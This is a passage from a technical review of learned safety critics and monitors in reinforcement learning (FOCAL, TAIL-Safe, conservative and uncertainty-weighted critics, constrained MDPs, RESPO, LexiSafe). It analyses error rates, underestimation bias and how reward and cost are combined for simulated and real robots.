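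The last column also overstates the critic's performance on the other tasks, because most of their steps were safe. The reported rates imply that about 14% of steps were unsafe in DroneRun, 16% in CarCircle and 26% in AntCircle. A critic that accepted every step would have scored about 86%, 84% and 74%.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, which mark every step before a violation as unsafe, even when the agent could still have avoided it. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates reflect the policy's later actions as well as the critic.

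The test also covers only the actions that the agent executed. The agent executes a rejected action only when the critic has rejected all 16 candidates, so a false rejection rate of 32.4% in DroneRun means that the critic rejected every candidate in about a third of the safe steps. The critic's error rates on randomly chosen actions could be quite different.

FOCAL nevertheless stayed within the average cost limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. In DroneRun and AntCircle, its average cost was 58% and 76% of the limit. The limit in these tasks is an average cost of 5 per run, so an agent can pass with several violations in every run.

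Keswani and colleagues also varied the number of candidate actions. With one candidate, the critic has nothing to choose between, but FOCAL still uses the critic's estimate of the state's safety to set how varied the policy's proposals are. The table gives the average cost as a share of the limit.

| Task | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
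| Hopper | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AntRun, BallCircle and BallRun | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Hopper, the critics made the agent safer, and its normalised reward rose from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.83 with 16. In Walker2d, the cost fell more slowly and the reward dropped from 0.75 with one candidate to 0.69 with 64. In the other three tasks, the cost was zero even when the critic could not reject anything, so the zero cost is not evidence that the critic classifies actions well.

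### A monitor that triggers recovery

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) monitors a robot arm that has learned from demonstrations to pick up a piece of candy or move it to a bowl. A learned network scores each moment by whether the camera can see the object, whether the image resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed. A critic predicts the lowest score in the rest of the run. If the prediction is below zero, a recovery procedure adjusts the proposed action step by step to raise the critic's prediction.

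To collect failures without risking the robot, the researchers built a simulated copy of the workspace from photographs. They ran the policy about 500 times per task while moving objects and adding noise, and about 40% of these runs failed. On held-out data, the critic had a false acceptance rate of 0.84% and a false rejection rate of 1.58%. It scored a randomly chosen safe state higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one 99.3% of the time.

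Most of the test states were probably easy to classify. In a separate comparison, the learned score for the current moment separated safe from unsafe states as well as the critic did, so looking ahead added almost nothing. This may be partly because the labels depend on the same score at later moments.

Ahmed and Begum also looked at harder states, where the current score was good but the run later failed. There, the critic's average scores for safe and unsafe states were 0.93 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.29 for the current score. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the critic would rank a safe and an unsafe state correctly about 74% of the time, and the current score about 58%. Looking ahead helps in these cases, but the critic is much less reliable than the 99.3% suggests.

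The paper reports a calibration error of 0.37, without giving a unit, and calls this reasonable. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, predicted and actual frequencies would differ by 37 percentage points on average, which is poor. If the figure is a percentage, the calibration is excellent. The critic can classify well at a threshold of zero in either case, but its score needs checking before it is used as a probability.

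With the monitor, the robot succeeded in all 200 simulated runs and all 50 real runs of each of the two tasks. Without it, the success rate was between 20% and 25%. This is strong evidence that the whole system helps, although 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. It is weaker evidence that the classifier is accurate, because a run can still succeed after an unnecessary recovery.

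Some of the gain may not come from the monitor either. In the simulated candy-picking task, the robot averaged 0.63 recoveries per run, so at least 37% of the runs had none. Only 20% of the runs without the monitor succeeded, so the runs with it may have started from easier positions.

The paper is unclear about how early the critic warns of a failure. It gives 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 in another, which is shorter than one 50-millisecond control step. The simulated copy predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot. The critic learned from that copy, so its false acceptance rate may be higher on the real robot than on the held-out data.

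### What a reward critic can do as an alarm

An agent without a safety critic may still produce useful warnings. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) studied two agents playing Beamrider, an Atari game in which enemies can destroy the player's ship. For the first, APE-X, the warning signal was the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values of the available actions. A large gap means that, according to the reward critic's estimates, the choice of action matters. For the second, A3C, the signal was the gap between the logarithms of the policy's action probabilities.

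When set to flag the 5% of steps with the largest gaps, the alarm caught 22% of the losses for APE-X and 47% for A3C at the step just before the ship's destruction. Flagging steps at random would catch about 5%. Only the APE-X result comes from a reward critic, so at this setting the reward critic's alarm caught over four times as many losses as random flagging but missed 78% of them.

The warnings also came late. Grushin and colleagues converted each gap into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before the chance of losing more than a set amount of reward reaches 5%. With a tolerated loss of 0.5, the margin for APE-X averaged 0.97 over all steps. It was still 0.99 four steps before the ship was destroyed, then fell to 0.50 two steps before and 0 at the last step. The warning came earlier for A3C, whose margin averaged 3.09 but was down to 0.82 four steps before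 the destruction. They did not test whether a human could save the ship in that time.

A gap between Q-values can also disappear when the danger is greatest. Once the car can no longer stop before the wall, every action leads to a crash, so the Q-values may be almost equal. The alarm would therefore give its strongest signal before the mistake that makes the crash unavoidable, and could stop after it.

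In a longer follow-up, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) compared the gap with what they call true criticality, the average reward lost when the agent takes a set number of random actions instead of its own. They estimated true criticality by running repeated simulations from the same step.

Earlier studies tested such alarms by making agents act badly at the steps with the highest alarm scores. That method finds false alarms but misses critical steps with low scores. Grushin and colleagues instead took one step from each of 1,000 runs, choosing half at random and half to cover the full range of scores. In Pong, an A3C agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its alarm appeared to underestimate how critical some situations were.

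Even a noisy alarm can give a useful upper bound on the true loss if researchers calibrate it on separate data. Grushin and colleagues used 800 of the 1,000 steps to estimate a bound that should hold 95% of the time. On the other 200 steps, it held 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. However, if the alarm misses many critical steps, the safety margins become so small that even fairly safe situations look dangerous.

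### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose a critic has a false acceptance rate of 8% and a false rejection rate of 7%, close to those of the receding-horizon critic on flat ground. It screens 10,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. It rejects 92 of the unsafe actions and accepts the other 8. It also rejects 693 of the 9,900 safe actions, so only about 12% of its 785 rejections are correct.

The same critic gives very different results when the share of unsafe actions changes.

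| Unsafe actions in 10,000 | Unsafe actions accepted | Total rejections | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,550 | 59% |
| 100 | 8 | 785 | 12% |
| 10 | about 1 | about 709 | 1.3% |

Overall accuracy hides this problem. With 100 unsafe actions, the critic classifies about 93% of all actions correctly, but a critic that accepts everything classifies 99% correctly. The share of accepted actions that are safe is also misleading, because it is 99.9% for this critic even though it accepts 8% of the unsafe actions.

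With its flat-ground error rates, SafeFall would accept about 17 of the 100 unsafe actions and reject about 241 actions, 83 of them correctly. It would miss 9 more unsafe actions than the more cautious critic but raise about 535 fewer false alarms. If the system can replace a rejected action with one that is nearly as good, false alarms do little harm and the more cautious critic is probably better. If every rejection stops the robot or calls a person, that critic's false alarms could make it unusable. For half of its rejections to be correct while it still catches 92 of the 100 unsafe actions, its false rejection rate would have to fall from 7% to about 0.9%.

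Tests with many unsafe examples measure false acceptance well, but they make rejections look more reliable than they will be in normal use. In one of the TAIL-Safe datasets, 70% of the states were unsafe and 99.3% of the critic's rejections were correct. If only 1% of states were unsafe, about 39% of its rejections would be correct, based on its held-out error rates.

The share of unsafe examples in the training data affects the critic's score. Ju and colleagues drew 80% of each training batch from unsafe examples so that the critic would not forget rare failures. If an otherwise ideal classifier trained on that mix predicts a 50% chance of failure, the true chance is only about 0.25% when 1% of real cases are unsafe. The ranking of actions can still be correct, but a designer using the score as a probability has to adjust it for the real share of unsafe cases.

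## Why do learned critics misjudge dangerous actions, and does added caution fix it?

Learned critics misjudge dangerous actions partly because they have few failures to learn from, and partly because training and action selection both favour actions whose risk is underestimated. Training a critic to overestimate risk reduced but did not eliminate failures in simulated robot tasks, and it can distort the scores that guide the policy. In one test, weighting the caution by the critic's uncertainty removed much of that distortion but did not clearly improve how well the critic separated safe from unsafe actions.

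### Failures disappear from the training data

An agent usually trains on a replay buffer, a store of its recent experience. If it fails once in 1,000 steps, a buffer of 100,000 steps holds about 100 failures. When the agent improves to one failure in a million steps, the buffer usually holds none. Training then keeps changing the critic's weights without any failure data to correct its scores for dangerous states.

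*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game. The player walks left or right on a hill, earns more reward the higher it stands, and dies if it goes past either edge. A standard Q-learning agent soon learned to avoid both edges, but with further training it began to move right in every state, because the reward rises in that direction, and fell off again. In CartPole, the agent's failures settled at a constant rate instead of stopping.

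Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network F that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the last few states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. F trains on equal numbers from each, so old failures stay in its training data however rare they become. The target for the agent's critic is then

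target = r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

In the hill game, agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Reward rose in all three Atari games, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before.

The researchers also tried replaying catastrophes more often, which did not help. The labels on the states before the catastrophe seem to matter. In CartPole, when F predicted danger only in the last five steps, it was too late to save the pole, so the researchers widened the window to 20 steps.

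Lipton and colleagues prove that with a perfect F, the penalty lowers the average reward per step by at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends in danger states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ was 40 in the hill game, so if that share exceeds 2.5%, the bound is larger than any possible loss. The method also puts the danger signal back into the reward score, so the agent's critic is a penalised critic. F could serve as a separate classifier, but Lipton and colleagues did not test it as one.

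### Updates spread errors and favour low estimates

Bootstrapping means training a critic on its own estimate for the next step. If that estimate is too low, the error spreads to earlier actions just as a correct warning would.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost favours underestimates, so random errors do more harm than they would if they averaged out. Suppose several actions have the same true cost, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed. On average, the lowest of 4 estimates is then 1.0 standard deviation too low, the lowest of 16 is 1.8, and the lowest of 64 is 2.3.

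Bootstrapping adds these errors up. If picking the lowest estimate makes the next-step value too low by b at every step, the total error settles at γb/(1 − γ). That is about 2.3b when γ is 0.7. When γ is 0.99 it is 99b, so an error of 0.001 per step can grow to about 0.1.

The policy has a similar effect in actor-critic methods, because training pushes it towards actions with favourable scores. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) describes how policies over-exploit regions where the critic's estimate is wrongly high. An agent whose critic overestimates reward wastes time on disappointing actions, while one whose critic underestimates cost takes dangerous ones.

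In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in two well-known algorithms that train under a cost limit. They compared each cost critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The critics consistently underestimated the cost in the environments tested. Gao and colleagues consider this a key reason such agents exceed their cost limits so often during training.

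An error that matters in a cost critic may be harmless in a reward critic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), which studies learning from recorded data, points out that a reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly. A cost critic also has to predict correctly whether the total cost exceeds the limit.

### Many candidates give an unsafe action many chances

Selection also affects a critic after training. Suppose a policy proposes 64 actions that are all unsafe, and the critic wrongly accepts each with an independent probability of 5%. The probability that at least one passes is

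1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

If a critic wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 16 unsafe candidates is 56%. To keep that chance at 5% with 64 unsafe candidates, the critic could wrongly accept only about 0.08% of unsafe actions.

Wrongly accepting a dangerous action matters most when the system has a safe alternative that the policy did not propose. For example, a car's policy might suggest 64 slightly different ways of holding speed while a backup policy could still brake. The backup policy would take over only if the critic rejected all 64, so one false acceptance would prevent it from braking. A rule that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk will then choose the one whose risk the critic underestimated most.

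However, the errors are rarely independent, because the same network scores all 64 actions in the same state and the actions may be nearly identical. If the actions form eight groups and the critic accepts or rejects each group as a whole, the probability that at least one action passes drops to 34%. If all 64 share one error, the probability is 5%, but the critic then accepts every action in the states where it is wrong, and drawing more candidates cannot reveal the mistake.

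If a policy has trained against the critic, the critic's error rate on that policy's actions may be higher than the rate measured on ordinary actions, because the policy has learned to propose actions that the critic accepts.

The risk is much smaller when some candidates are safe. If half of the 64 are safe and the critic accepts 90% of those, about 29 safe actions and 1.6 unsafe ones pass, so a random choice among them is unsafe about 5% of the time. Choosing the one with the highest predicted reward could be riskier, because dangerous actions often earn high rewards. In the FOCAL experiments by Keswani and colleagues, however, costs in two tasks fell as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64, so the benefit of having more candidates outweighed the selection effect in those tasks.

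### Unfamiliar actions and hidden information

A critic learns only from recorded actions, so its score for any other action is partly a guess that depends on how the network generalizes. An agent that learns online can correct a false acceptance by taking the action and failing, but it may never correct a false rejection because it avoids the actions it rejects. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot correct either error by trying the action.

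A critic can also lack information about the current situation. Suppose its only input is a single camera image of a wall 40 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h can stop in time and one at 100 km/h cannot avoid a crash, but the image looks the same in both cases. If 5% of the training images came from fast cars, the most accurate undiscounted failure score for this image is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier always accepts the image, even when the car is going too fast to avoid a crash.

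More training data of the same kind would only reinforce the critic's estimate of 0.05. The input has to include more information, such as the car's speed or several successive images. A more cautious critic could reject the image, but it would then reject the slow cars too.

### Training a critic to overestimate risk

The conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues addresses underestimation by changing the training loss. It combines the usual error with a term that raises some scores and lowers others:

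loss = ½(Q − target)² + α(average Q of recorded actions − average Q of the policy's actions)

Minimising the second part raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the predicted risk of actions in the data. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the reward scores of unfamiliar actions, but the sign has to be reversed for risk.

The loss does not raise every score. If the critic could fit each score separately, one round of training would give

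Q = target + α(π/β − 1)

where π is how often the policy chooses the action in that state and β is how often the data contains it. With the α of 0.5 used in the experiments, an action that the policy chooses twice as often as the data gains 0.5, while one it chooses half as often loses 0.25. The average over the policy's own choices is too high, as intended, but the risk of a rarely chosen action can be too low. The agent then takes the lowest-scoring of up to 100 candidates, which favours exactly those actions. A real network cannot fit every score separately, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

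The acceptance threshold changes during training:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, the threshold is never above 0.0003. It is negative whenever more than 3% of recent episodes failed. No action with a risk score of zero or more can then pass, and the agent must take the action with the lowest score, so the filter often works as a ranking.

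Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each policy update keeps the probability of failure below

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γM/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk of the new policy's actions relative to the old policy's. δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and M is the largest change in failure risk, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. The critic's overestimation therefore has to offset the risk that each policy change adds.

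With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the last term is about 1,400M and the overestimation term is 100Δ. If sampling error is negligible, the bound stays within χ only if Δ is at least 14 times M. The paper's condition for choosing α uses the worst case, M = 2, which requires a Δ of 28, but scores between 0 and 1 cannot produce an overestimate that large. If an update changes the risk in every state by no more than 0.001, a Δ of 0.014 is enough, but nobody can check in advance that the change will be that small.

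The proof also assumes that every executed action passes the threshold. The implementation breaks this assumption when none of the 100 candidate actions passes. The authors acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks: steering a point-like agent past traps, steering a car past traps, pushing a block without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and walking with a four-legged robot. Compared with earlier methods, the conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50%, with similar or better task reward. An agent with an ensemble of 20 ordinary safety critics also got close to zero failures, but later in training.

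That ensemble is the most useful comparison because it also has a safety critic and differs mainly in how it handles errors. The comparison supports the conservative loss, although each result comes from only four training runs. The amount of inflation seems to matter little, since α values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 performed almost equally well. Even with χ set to zero, quite a few failures occurred, mostly at the start, before the critic had learned to recognize failure.

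### Concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that conservative critics overestimate risk over large regions and make dangerous actions hard to tell from merely unfamiliar ones. The policy improves by following the slope of the predicted cost, which shows how a small change in the action would change the danger. If almost every action scores high, the slope gives no useful direction.

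The Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) predicts cumulative cost and weights the extra caution for each recorded example. The weight is larger if the prediction depends on network parameters that few other examples constrain, and it doubles if the predicted cost is above average. Well-understood safe actions should therefore keep accurate scores.

A second step, called refinement, pulls the scores of the most uncertain examples towards an average of the costs of nearby, better-understood examples. A limit on how far the scores may move keeps training stable. Averaging neighbours assumes that danger changes gradually, but it changes abruptly at the edge of the doomed region. The formula also appears to average single-step costs, although the critic predicts a total over many steps, so refinement could pull the scores too low.

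The main loss has a similar problem. Bethell and colleagues write that it overestimates the cost of alternative actions, but minimising the printed formula lowers those actions' scores and raises the recorded action's score. The same formula appears in the extended abstract of *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026). It may be a misprint, but it is unclear what produced the results.

The three critics' predicted cost maps were compared with the true map in one task, CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach a goal among 20 hazards.

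| Error (lower is better) | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the cost map | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Contrast between safe and hazardous areas | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
| Concentration of predicted hazards | 2.50 ± 0.67 | 3.02 ± 0.27 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

USC has by far the smallest slope error, 83% below the standard critic's, so its scores should be better for training a policy. For a classifier, the contrast between safe and hazardous areas matters more, and the conservative critic has the smallest error on that measure. The spreads overlap, so this ranking is uncertain. The paper doesn't report false acceptances or false rejections.

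Bethell and colleagues attribute the conservative critic's good contrast to uniform inflation, but adding the same amount to every score would change neither the contrast nor the slopes. The inflation must have been uneven, as the critic's loss function would suggest.

During training, USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of six tasks. In CarGoal2 it was 5.05 against a limit of 5, compared with 5.28 for the conservative critic and 4.94 for a method that adjusts the multiplier λ automatically. The spreads around these averages ranged from 1.3 to 2.3. In CarButton1, where the car must press the right button, USC's average cost was 6.02 and the conservative critic's was 5.57, although USC earned more reward. The paper highlights a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, measured against an agent with no safety mechanism.

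The researchers then ran each trained agent ten times. The table gives the average cost and the share of runs that completed the task. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is an established algorithm that limits cost at each policy update.

| Task | Cost limit | Standard critic | Conservative critic | CPO | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.8 / 100% | 2.0 / 100% | 7.8 / 100% | 0.7 / 100% |
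| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.2 / 100% | 27.0 / 100% | 21.5 / 100% | 20.3 / 100% |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 0.0 / 50% | 7.9 / 70% | 43.7 / 100% | 15.9 / 100% |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 0.0 / 0% | 14.1 / 80% | 47.3 / 100% | 13.6 / 100% |

USC completed every run, and its average cost was lower than CPO's in all four tasks. The standard critic had zero cost in CarButton2, but its agent never pressed the right button, so this result doesn't show that it could do the task safely. USC's cost in CarGoal2 was still four times the limit, with a spread of 24.6, so ten runs are not enough to show that it was safer there than CPO or the conservative critic.

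The deployment costs and the limit may be on different scales. The appendix sets the cost of touching a hazard at 0.2, but every average cost in the table has at most one decimal place, as an average of ten whole numbers would. If each contact counted as 1 in deployment, USC's average cost of 20.3 would be about 4.1 on the training scale, which is within the limit. The paper does not mention a change of scale.

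### Ensembles, cost distributions and stored failures

Critics trained separately can disagree about an unfamiliar action, and a system can use that disagreement as a warning. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest of four predicted costs, so one critic's underestimate is not enough to get an action accepted. *Don't Trade Off Safety* instead takes the average of the critics' predictions and adds a multiple of their standard deviation.

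If each of four critics independently accepted 5% of unsafe actions, all four would accept about 0.0006% of them. But if each also independently rejected 7% of safe actions, at least one critic would reject about 25% of the safe actions. Critics that learn from the same data are likely to share errors, which weakens both effects. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, for example, train their ensemble on identical batches and vary only the starting weights. The shielding paper calls its use of the maximum a heuristic, not a guarantee.

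*BCPPO* (2026) trains its cost critics on different random subsets of the data and makes the policy more cautious where they disagree. The paper stresses that disagreement measures how sensitive the critics are to their training, not how random the outcomes are. In the camera example, four critics could therefore agree on 0.05, and the policy would become no more cautious.

Distributional critics address randomness by predicting a range of possible costs instead of one average. Suppose one action always has a cost of 1, and another has a cost of 20 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. Both have an average cost of 1. The average over the worst 10% of outcomes, called conditional value at risk, is 1 for the first action and 10 for the second.

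A distribution can also separate the delay before failure from the probability of failure. With γ at 0.9, certain failure in 30 steps and a 5% chance of immediate failure have almost the same average score. The first gives 0.042 every time, while the second gives 0.9 in one case out of 20 and 0 otherwise. If the signal is an undiscounted failure indicator, however, the distribution contains only the probability of failure.

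*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (2025) reports that a simulated mobile robot moving among moving obstacles had fewer collisions and reached more goals than with methods that use only the average. But a distributional critic still learns by bootstrapping, so it can also predict costs that are too low. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) counters this by discarding the lowest predicted costs.

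Published results often do not show whether cautious critics prevent the worst episodes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains a critic to predict the distribution of costs and estimates the average of that distribution's upper tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that the method's results on a standard set of safety tasks give only the average cost per episode, which can stay within the limit even when a few episodes far exceed it.

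Gao and colleagues also store failures, but use them to adjust a separate cost critic. Their method, MICE, stores compressed versions of unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. They report significantly fewer violations, with task performance comparable to other methods.

MICE can still forget unsafe states because it stores only those that the previous version of the policy visited. A policy that stops failing therefore adds no new ones. The weight on the extra cost includes a factor γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. With γ at 0.99, this factor falls below 1% after 459 updates. This decay helps Gao and colleagues prove that the critic's estimates converge, but it also removes the added caution over time.

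### When safe and unsafe cases overlap

Added caution cannot help a classifier separate cases that look the same to it. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, studied an extreme case in which a classifier accepts or rejects a series of random changes to the weights of a neural network that controls a simulated robot. This differs from judging single actions, but the classifier can make the same two errors, accepting something unsafe or rejecting something safe.

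All 18 classifiers failed the test. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained along the way, accepted 2% of unsafe changes but only 1% of safe ones, and eventually rejected everything. A deep network that classified its training examples perfectly did little better on new ones.

The test is stricter than most applications need. It requires the expected number of false acceptances to stay finite over an endless series of changes, while the number of accepted safe changes grows without limit. Any classifier with a constant error rate fails, however small the rate. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), the companion theory paper, also assumes in its main theorems that the mix of safe and unsafe proposals stays constant. In three of the simulated robot tasks, the averages for safe and unsafe changes were less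 than 0.1 standard deviations apart, so a classifier had almost nothing to learn.

Scrivens proposes accepting only changes small enough that a known safety margin covers their effects. The method accepted no unsafe changes in most tests, but in one of five runs with added obstacles it accepted 6 in 400 checks. Unlike a learned critic, it also needs a controller already known to be safe.

Another experiment with artificial data is more relevant to critics because its safe and unsafe cases were up to 2 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe cases and 18.5% of unsafe ones. By Scrivens's formula, even an ideal classifier would have to reject 81% of the safe cases to limit expected false acceptances to one in 500. The same trade-off applies to a critic whose scores overlap as much, and only better information or better training can reduce the overlap.

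## Can reward and safety be recombined without hiding the danger?

An agent has to choose one action at a time, so a system with separate reward and safety scores must combine them somewhere. The danger stays visible if the system keeps the separate safety score after combining them. However, most methods still train the policy on a weighted sum of the two, so enough reward can outweigh any danger. One alternative caps future reward with a learned safety value. It did well in simulated tests, but where exact answers were available, it beat separately computed critics only when the safety signal was multiplied by a very large factor.

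### A budget, two critics and a multiplier

The standard model for keeping the signals apart is the constrained Markov decision process, which Altman described in a 1999 book of that name. It adds a cost at each step and a budget d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent has to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r is the expected discounted return of policy π and J_c is its expected discounted cost. A reward critic and a cost critic learn the corresponding values for each action. To train a single policy from both, the algorithm puts a price λ on cost, called the multiplier, and looks for

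min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)]

In practice, it alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(observed cost − d)}

With a budget of 5, an observed cost of 9 and a step size η of 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × (9 − 5) = 0.2. If the cost later drops to 3, the next update lowers λ by 0.1.

If an action's score is its predicted return minus λ times its predicted cost, raising λ by 0.2 can change which action scores higher. Suppose one action has a predicted return of 12 and a predicted cost of 6, and another has a return of 7 and a cost of 1.5. The first action scores higher when λ is 1 (6 versus 5.5), but the second scores higher when λ is 1.2 (5.2 versus 4.8).

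Separate critics keep the predicted costs of 6 and 1.5 readable at any λ, and would also distinguish the three actions that tied under a fixed penalty. The designer can set a limit in units of cost instead of guessing a penalty. But the policy still learns only from the weighted sum. With λ at 1.2, it chooses an action with a cost of 6 over a harmless one whenever the extra return exceeds 7.2.

### What an average budget leaves out

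The budget limits the average cost over many runs, so a few runs can far exceed it. It also does not set a threshold for single actions. If the budget is 5, an action with a predicted cost of 8 can be acceptable when the agent rarely reaches the state where it takes that action, while one with a predicted cost of 3 can break the budget if every run has already cost 4 by then. The cost critic predicts how much cost will follow an action, but the designer still has to decide how much to allow in a given state.

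Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that designers usually set the budget above zero, which makes little sense for collisions. But if the budget is zero, λ can never decrease, because costs are never negative and so the observed cost can never fall below the budget. Any cost the agent cannot avoid pushes λ higher until reward hardly matters. When Ganai and colleagues trained a standard multiplier method with a budget of zero, it committed few violations but earned almost no reward.

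### Changing the goal where failure is unavoidable

Their own method, RESPO, adds a function p(s) that estimates the probability of ever breaking a constraint from state s, and trains it much as SQRL trains its safety critic. The policy then maximises

(1 − p)(V_r − λV_c) − p·V_c

where V_r and V_c are the predicted return and cost. If p is 0, this is the usual weighted sum. If p is 1, reward disappears from the objective and the agent only tries to reduce cost. The update for λ also gives little weight to states where p is high, so unavoidable costs no longer drive up the price everywhere else.

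An earlier method, RCRL, handled unavoidable failure by minimising the worst future violation. If the worst violation ahead has a size of 5, repeated violations of size 4 do not change the maximum, so the agent has no incentive to stop them. RESPO instead minimises the discounted sum of violations. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, that sum grows without limit if the agent stays in violation forever, but remains bounded if it takes a finite route back to safety. Ganai and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to safety whenever any policy can.

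The function p should describe the safest possible policy, but it learns from what the current policy does. The convergence proof therefore requires different learning speeds, with the critics fastest, then the policy, then p, and λ slowest. The proof covers finite systems and guarantees only a locally optimal policy. In two test tasks, making p learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower reduced the reward. If p learned too fast, it reflected the current policy's failings, and if it learned too slowly, λ could become very large in the meantime.

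Across simulated tasks with up to 76 observed variables, RESPO generally earned the most reward of the safety methods, with few or no safety violations. In a task where a robot had to press the correct button among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but committed over three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also had two drones fly through a tunnel one at a time, prioritizing avoiding the walls over keeping their distance from each other. With RESPO, the drones never hit the walls and only occasionally broke the distance limits, while the other methods compared caused wall collisions.

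### Putting safety first in the order of training

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, build the priority into the training sequence for agents that learn from recorded data. Each round of training has a cost phase followed by a reward phase. In both phases, the policy imitates recorded actions but copies some more strongly than others. At the default settings, the weights are

cost phase: exp(−A_c)

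reward phase: exp(A_r − λA_c)

A_c and A_r measure how far an action's predicted cost and return are above the usual level for that state. Suppose both are 1 for some action. The cost phase gives that action a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for an ordinary action. With λ at 0.5, the reward phase gives it a weight of 1.65. The reward phase can therefore strengthen an action that the cost phase has just weakened, so running the cost phase first does not by itself give safety priority in the final policy.

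The theory has the same gap, because neither of these two theorems limits the cost of the final policy, which depends on λ. One limits the policy's cost after the cost phase, and the other limits how much reward the policy loses after the reward phase. Yang and colleagues suggest setting λ from the average cost in a batch of recorded data, but that data reflects the old policy's behaviour. If the recorded cost averages 9 and the budget is 5, λ would keep rising even after the new policy had met the budget.

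LexiSafe stayed within the cost limit on all 12 simulated tasks, as did two of the five methods it was compared with. The table averages the published results for these three methods across the 12 tasks.

| Method | Normalised reward | Cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 56% |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 20% |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 6% |

LexiSafe earned the most reward but used nearly three times as much of the cost limit as LSPC-O. That is acceptable if cost matters only above the limit, but not if every unit of cost is a collision.

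Yang and colleagues also tested a version of LexiSafe with several ranked costs in a driving simulator. It met the limits on crashes and speeding regardless of which was ranked first. An agent trained on reward minus a fixed weighted sum of the two costs failed to meet them reliably, even with a weight of 5,000 on crashes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the ranking, because LexiSafe could adjust its multipliers during training and the other agent's weights were fixed.

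### Being cautious about two uncertain scores

When several critics disagree, an algorithm can use the lowest estimate of each score separately, or the estimates from the critic with the lowest total. The second method can hide danger. Suppose one critic predicts 9 for safety and 3 for reward, and another predicts 6 and 8, where higher safety scores mean less danger. The first critic has the lower total, so the algorithm would use its safety estimate of 9, even though the other critic predicts 6.

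Caution about each score separately avoids this but can be excessive. If the critics that rate safety low tend to rate reward high, an algorithm that takes the lowest value of each assumes a combination that none of them predicts. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026), in *COP-Q*, adjust for this by using the correlation ρ between the critics' two predictions:

safety estimate = μ_c − βσ_c·u_c

reward estimate = μ_r − βσ_r(ρ·u_c + √(1 − ρ²)·u_r)

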